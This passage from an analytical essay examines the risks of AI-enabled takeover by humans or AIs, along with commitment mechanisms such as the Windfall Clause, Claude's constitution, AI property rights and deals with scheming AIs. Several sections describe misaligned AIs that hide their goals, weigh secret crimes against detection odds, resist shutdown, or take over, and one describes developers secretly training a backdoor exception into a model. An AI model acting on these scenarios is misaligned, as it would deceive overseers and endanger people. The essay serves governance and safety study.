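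This danger accounts for much of Herd's 1–10% estimate. He thinks truly sadistic people may be less than 1% of humanity but are overrepresented among the powerful. Suppose the chance of a sadistic ruler is 5%. If his rule would be as bad as a decent ruler's would be good, the expected value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 of a good future. If it would be 20 times as bad, the expected value is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, slightly worse than having no future. The result can therefore depend more on how bad we consider extreme suffering to be than on whether most people are nice.

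Such a ruler is much more dangerous than any in the past because he could rule permanently. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. If Stalin had had an obedient AI and a cure for ageing, he might still be in power, and those prisoners might not have been freed.

Herd suggests that a small group would be safer than one person, since its other members could outvote a sadist. If each of five members independently has a 5% chance of being malevolent, there is only about a 0.1% chance that most of them are malevolent. But people who seize power together aren't a random sample, and they tend to choose allies who resemble them. They may also turn on one another, like Bostrom's group of 60 that shrinks to 20. An AI that refused to help any member against the rest might prevent this.

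### Would we prefer the machine?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, suggests in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025) that a human-level AI might live up to human moral standards better than a typical person does. Current models are mostly more patient, honest and selfless than people. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, while developers can choose what to reward in an AI and can watch it much more closely. A person who takes over the world is also unlikely to be typical.

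This comparison has to assume that the AI took over, which weakens it. If an AI seizes power against its developers' wishes, its apparent kindness was false or at least incomplete, so we can infer much less about it from the good behaviour of current models. It might value something we would find meaningless, whereas a human ruler would almost certainly have some attachment to human company, beauty and affection. Davidson recognises this problem and presents the essay as rough notes.

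The two kinds of takeover would probably cause different harms. A misaligned AI might kill everyone because they were in its way. Most human rulers would want other people around, so extinction seems less likely, but the survivors would depend on someone who might enjoy dominating them. Greenblatt estimates that about half of humanity would die after an AI takeover, a figure that would seem much too high for a human one. A fair comparison also has to include the risk that a human coup turns into an AI takeover.

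### An AI that can refuse

A value-aligned AI might prevent a human takeover by refusing to take part. Anthropic tried to write this into the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. The constitution says that people who grab power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and that Claude should think of itself as one of these "many hands". Claude should refuse to help with a power grab, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution also lists helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society among the few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument.

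Claude is supposed to judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate by asking whether the process is fair, whether the power remains answerable to courts, elections or a free press, and whether anyone is hiding what they are doing. These tests work well for a coup but less well for a government that first changes the law and then gives legal orders.

The constitution also limits Claude to conscientious objection. It can object openly and withhold its help, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage the work, escape, or resist correction or shutdown by those properly responsible for it. Anthropic's reason is that Claude's training may have gone wrong without anyone noticing. An assistant that had learned never to write erotica, for example, might grow into a superintelligence that considered human sexuality immoral and tried to abolish it. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues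 similarly that the makers of an AI that answers to no one can't be sure how well aligned it is, and might want an off switch if it tried something crazy.

But whoever can shut down an AI can also shut down one that refuses for good reasons, and then train one that doesn't refuse. An AI's refusal protects people only if its controllers can't easily replace it, or if replacing it takes long enough for others to notice. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models but not every specialised one, and other developers don't have to follow it. Cousin_it would expect a ruler to choose the most compliant AI available.

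Even if nobody could remove Claude's values, someone had to choose them. Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution, with comments from outside experts and Claude models. The company can revise it, and the public didn't vote on it. Most people share many of its values, such as honesty and care for others, but people disagree sharply about which governments are legitimate and how much freedom to trade for safety. A value-aligned superintelligence would settle some of those disagreements for everyone.

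The people who trained the AI would also be in the best position to exempt themselves. They could publish instructions for it to refuse every seizure of power, and secretly train it to make an exception for their own. Outsiders would not discover the exception by testing the AI with requests from other people, even if it refused a thousand of them.

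## Can a promise to share be made to hold?

Someone who might one day command an obedient superintelligence could promise now to share half of what it brings. The promise is easy to make because the power may never arrive, and half of an unlikely fortune doesn't feel like much to give up. If the power does arrive, keeping the promise means giving up half of everything, and there may be nobody left who can enforce it. The same commitment problem can push states into war when one of them is gaining strength.

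Some rulers have got round this problem by giving other people the means to punish them, and have become richer or stronger as a result.

### The king's credit

In 1617 James I of England borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for a year at 10%. At the end of the year he paid the interest, refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 it lowered the rate to 8%, and it did not repay the lenders until 1628.

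A king who expects to borrow again has some reason to repay. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) explains that this reason often fails because a king fighting for survival badly needs money and cares much less about his credit in ten years' time. Kings also defaulted when they found a better lender. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. The old lenders lost their protection when the king no longer needed them, and workers whom a machine can replace are in a similar position.

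In 1688 James II's opponents drove him out, and Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary on new terms. Only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it could audit what the government spent. The king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. North and Weingast think these terms lasted for two reasons. The king's opponents had dethroned two kings, so the next king had to take the threat of being dethroned seriously. Parliament also voted William enough money to fight France, which gave him less reason to seize it.

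The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national income to about 40%. It paid 14% interest on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, 6–8% by the end of the decade and 3% in the 1730s.

A king might want other people to be able to punish him for defaulting, because that can make his loans cheaper. In an invented example, lenders can earn 4% from a safe borrower and think the king has a 9% chance of repaying nothing, so they need to charge him about 14%. If the threat of punishment convinces them that he will repay, he can borrow at 4%. He loses the option of defaulting but saves about 10 percentage points of interest on every loan.

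The interest rates are the weaker part of the English evidence. Another paper called *Constitutions and Commitment*, by Sussman and Yafeh, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high for decades after 1688 and even rose, and that interest rates moved a good deal with wars and political instability. Cox (2012) notes that other things did change sharply after the Revolution. The growth in borrowing is harder to dismiss, although a country fighting a large war would presumably have tried to borrow more under any constitution.

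Even on the favourable reading, the king's opponents forced these terms on the Crown after a civil war and a revolution. North and Weingast think England might well have developed as France and Spain did if the Stuarts had had a standing army.

### Why a leader might want a court that can depose him

A leader who is still trying to win power may have reason to accept such limits willingly. Myerson (2008), *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a leader who can take over an island only if enough captains fight for him. He promises to pay them out of the island's revenue. After he wins, he doesn't need them until the next challenger arrives, so he is tempted to keep the money.

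In one of Myerson's examples, the island yields 90 units a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and everyone discounts the future at 5% a year. Rivals bring 30 captains, and to match them the leader has to pay 30 captains 2.5 units each per year, which leaves him 15 units a year. If he keeps his word, his position is worth 100 units. If he pays nobody, he keeps all 90 units a year until the next challenger defeats him, and his position is worth 360 units.

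If the captains' only recourse is to desert the leader at the next battle, he will cheat them. They foresee this, so none of them will fight for him. But if they meet regularly and can depose him as soon as he cheats one of them, he gains nothing by cheating, so he pays them. The leader does better by creating a court where they can remove him, because without it he never gets the island.

In the same example, if the captains can only desert, the share of revenue that the leader can credibly promise his supporters shrinks as challenges become rarer. With *h* expected challenges per year and the same 5% discounting, that share is at most *h*/(*h* + 0.05). The limit is 80% with a challenge every five years, about 2% with one every thousand years, and zero if no challenge will ever come.

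A limit of this kind still allows very small promises, such as a billionth of the revenue, even if a challenge came only once in 20 billion years. But the promise would be to people whose help the leader will need against the challenger, and humans may have nothing to offer a superintelligence in such a fight. Myerson points out that a leader can cheat people whom his court regards as outsiders without losing anyone's trust.

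He also accepts that some rulers, such as Stalin and Ivan the Terrible, terrorised their courtiers by making them too suspicious of one another to act together. He treats these as exceptions, because supporters who had foreseen such a reign wouldn't have helped to start it. That is a fair argument about leaders who need human captains, but someone who takes over with AI soldiers doesn't have to persuade anyone that he will treat them well.

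A court or constitution with no power of its own does little to make a promise to share hold. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain dictators only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which makes those people potential challengers. Accepting restraint is therefore risky for the ruler. *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization* (Myerson 2008) models a ruler who can attract investment and collect more revenue by liberalising, but who also becomes easier to overthrow. He has to weigh the revenue against that risk. A ruler whose AI builds all the factories doesn't need investors, so he has only the risk to consider.

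Myerson's captains and the English Parliament could hold a ruler to his promise because they could still hurt him after he made it. Leading states that limited their own power while they were ahead also faced others who could still hurt them. A promise to share the gains from AI would need someone who could still hurt the actor that made it.

### A tenth of five trillion dollars

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract now to give away part of any profits so large that only a breakthrough in AI could explain them. Profits would start to count as a windfall at about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The paper's illustrative version of the contract works like an income tax.

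| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total it owes about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits. The rates are higher for larger profits, so a company that earned half of gross world product would owe about $58 trillion a year, or 44% of its profits.

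The small payments in the second band are partly for practice. A company that has made them for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant the contract to be binding, and the people who distribute the money can learn how before the amounts become enormous.

A company can afford to sign because the windfall is so unlikely. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, suppose that it has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, and discount its payments at 10% a year. They put the expected cost today at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. (Their assumptions seem to give closer to $1 billion, which hardly changes the point.)

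The low expected cost also helps make the contract legal. Directors of American companies have to act in their company's interest, but courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had valued the company at only $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion, but they were a reasonable bet when the company granted them.

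Signing might also make the race for AI less intense. In the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), companies that have all pledged part of their winnings compete for a smaller prize. But companies have to pledge early, because one that already expects a windfall has much more to lose by signing. And if only some companies sign, investors may prefer those that don't.

Lawyers could probably prevent the ordinary ways of cheating. The contract could cover subsidiaries, so that a company couldn't avoid paying by moving its profits into one. If the company sold its AI to another that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit, and the seller would owe part of it. Paying the profits out to shareholders first would be illegal.

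All of this assumes that courts still work. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company with a windfall would be one of the most powerful agents in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts in stable countries, making the company pay the other side's lawyers, giving those who distribute the money an ownership stake, and giving them access to any AI that would help the company in court. The last two suggestions are the most promising, because they would make the company share a little power as well as money. But the shorter paper concedes that the clause alone probably can't stop a company that deliberately ignores it.

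### The profit cap and the pause

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019. It limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything beyond the limit would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. OpenAI says its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new for-profit company and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

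The new terms are better for the Foundation if the company is an ordinary success, and much worse in the extreme success that the cap was meant for. Suppose, for simplicity, that the old caps totaled $1 trillion and the Foundation never gets the extra shares. If the company ends up worth $1.2 trillion, the Foundation's 26% is worth $312 billion, compared with the $200 billion it would have received under the cap. If the company ends up worth $100 trillion, the 26% is worth $26 trillion, compared with $99 trillion under the cap.

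The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities in the states where OpenAI is incorporated and has its headquarters, so they could have challenged the change in court. They let it go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions. For example, the Foundation still appoints the company's directors, and on safety and security those directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' profits. The attorneys general won these conditions because OpenAI needed their consent. But the original promise did not last long enough for any windfall to test it.

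Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for more dangerous models. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Dropping the pledge isn't proof of bad faith, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. Anthropic might be right that a lone pause would do little good. But Anthropic wrote the pledge itself and could rewrite it. The pledge became hard to keep before Anthropic had anything close to overwhelming power, because its rivals had made no promises that would have let it pause safely.

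### Property for machines

Under other proposals, humans and AI systems would make the promises to each other. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* starts with a game between humanity and a misaligned AI of roughly comparable strength. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. In the table, the first number is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
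|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with a third of what they could have had.

Salib and Goldstein propose changing the game by letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who break them. Humans and AIs could then trade, and each would lose the future gains from trade by destroying the other. Suppose trade is worth 300 units per period to each side, with a discount factor of 0.9. Trading forever then adds 3,000 units, so peace is worth 6,000 to each side and attacking a peaceful opponent is worth only 5,000. (These trading figures are invented.)

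Rights make mutual peace an equilibrium, but they don't guarantee it. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because it's still better to attack someone who is attacking you. Each side therefore needs some reason to trust the other before it can relax. Humans would have to show that they would respect the AI's property even when doing so was inconvenient, and some governments don't do that even for their own citizens.

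The peace also depends on trade staying valuable. If machines replace most of what the AI buys from people, and trade falls to 100 units per period, peace is worth 4,000 and the AI does better by attacking. The right to sue wouldn't help then, because damages protect people only if someone can make the AI pay, and no one could force an AI with a decisive strategic advantage to do so. Salib and Goldstein's argument is about an AI that could still lose, so this limits how long their solution lasts but doesn't refute it for that period.

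Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, makes a broader case for giving AIs legal freedoms. He imagines an AI about as capable as a person that wants as many paperclips as possible. Theft or fraud might get it arrested or deactivated, and it can't make paperclips while switched off. If it can own property, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly. Barnett thinks a well-chosen set of rights would give the great majority of misaligned AIs no strong reason to harm anyone.

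A critic objected that the same AI would want to break whatever rules remained. Owning property gets it more paperclips than owning nothing, but it might get even more by also secretly starting a pandemic. Most people don't spend their time planning undetectable crimes, and the critic thinks this is largely because they want to fit in, which an AI might not. Barnett replied that people mostly follow rules because crime tends not to benefit them, and that cheating spreads quickly when it does, as it has among students since chatbots arrived.

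If Barnett is right about people, his argument depends even more on the police. Suppose an AI owns 100 units and could double them by secretly committing a crime, but would lose everything if caught. It obeys the law as long as the chance of getting caught is above 50%. An AI that is better than the police at hiding evidence might cut that chance to 10%, and one that controls the police can cut it to zero.

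Barnett thinks AIs might not turn on people even once they could. He expects humans to become less and less relevant to AIs' goals, so AIs would have less reason to fight them, much as hunter-gatherers today rarely get in anyone's way. But hunter-gatherers have lost most of their land to people who never saw them as a threat. Property rights would protect humans from a similar loss only if AIs kept enforcing those rights, perhaps because they relied on the same rules among themselves.

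### Paying an AI that can't make us pay

In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider the opposite situation, in which humans hold the power and an AI has to trust them. The AI is misaligned and hides its goals, but is not yet strong enough to take over. Newer models will soon replace it, so waiting won't improve its chances much. It might therefore accept a promise of future resources in exchange for admitting that it is misaligned, or for doing honest work on making later systems safe.

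Suppose an AI thinks it has a 1% chance of taking over. If its preferences are scope-sensitive and it trusts people completely, it will want more than 1% of everything before it gives up that chance. If it thinks people are only 50% likely to keep their promise, it will want more than 2%. An AI with satiable preferences would settle for far less, but people would still have to offer it more if it trusted them less.

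An AI offered payment for confessing has good reason to distrust the offer. By the time the payment is due, its developers may have shut it down, and it can't sue them or go on strike. They could also have invented the offer as a test, since companies routinely put AI systems in made-up situations to see how they behave. The developers have reason to distrust the AI too, because it might confess to something minor and go on hiding the rest.

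Developers could make their promises more credible by keeping small ones to today's systems and by adopting a public policy of never lying to an AI about a deal. Later AI systems could then learn from the record whether people pay, which gives developers a selfish reason to pay as long as they still need later systems to cooperate. After that, payment would depend on conscience or on human courts. Courts could enforce payment if, for example, a company had placed the money with an independent trustee who had a legal duty to hand it over.

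A deal of this kind can survive the AI's loss of power because some people can hold others to a promise made to the AI. The reverse deal, in which the AI promises to spare people after taking over, is much weaker because no trustee could hold the AI to its word unless the trustee was strong enough to resist it.

### Acting before anyone has won

Every arrangement discussed so far weakens as one side becomes too powerful for the others to challenge, so it may be easier to prevent anyone from gaining that much power than to bargain with them afterwards. Countries or companies could try to keep several AI developers roughly equal in power, so that none could defeat the rest. They could also make sure that courts, legislatures and the public had AI systems as good as those of the companies that these groups are supposed to check, which would extend O'Keefe's idea of giving the other side access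 to the AI.

Dispersing power also has dangers. Herd's objection that widely available superintelligence would let anyone invent new weapons applies here. Suppose ten independent actors each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, by malice or by accident. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 1% per year and 63% over a century. For a single actor with a 0.1% annual risk, the chance over a century is about 10%. Rivals also have reason to rush, as Anthropic's abandoned pause suggests, and if they go to war, people who are in the way may die.

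One possible answer is to divide control over a few systems instead of building more of them. The English settlement did something like this. It kept one treasury and one government, but the Crown had to propose spending, Parliament had to approve it, and independent judges could rule on disputes. North and Weingast think this also kept Parliament from behaving like the kings it had restrained. Similarly, a single powerful AI might need the consent of several institutions to act on major questions, with each institution holding part of what was needed to run it.

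An AI that could act only with the consent of several institutions would avoid some of the risks of ten competing superintelligences, but it would be hard to build. The AI would have to be unable, or sincerely unwilling, to act without that consent, so developers would have to solve a good part of the alignment problem first. The institutions would have to be in place before any one of them could override the others, and they could still conspire. Governments also have an obvious reason to resist giving a foreign rival a veto over their most powerful technology.

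Even if the holders of power made one another keep their promises, they might do so only for their own benefit. Parliament in the 1690s represented people with property, and the Crown kept its promises to them because they could withhold money or remove the king. Most English adults had no vote until 1918.
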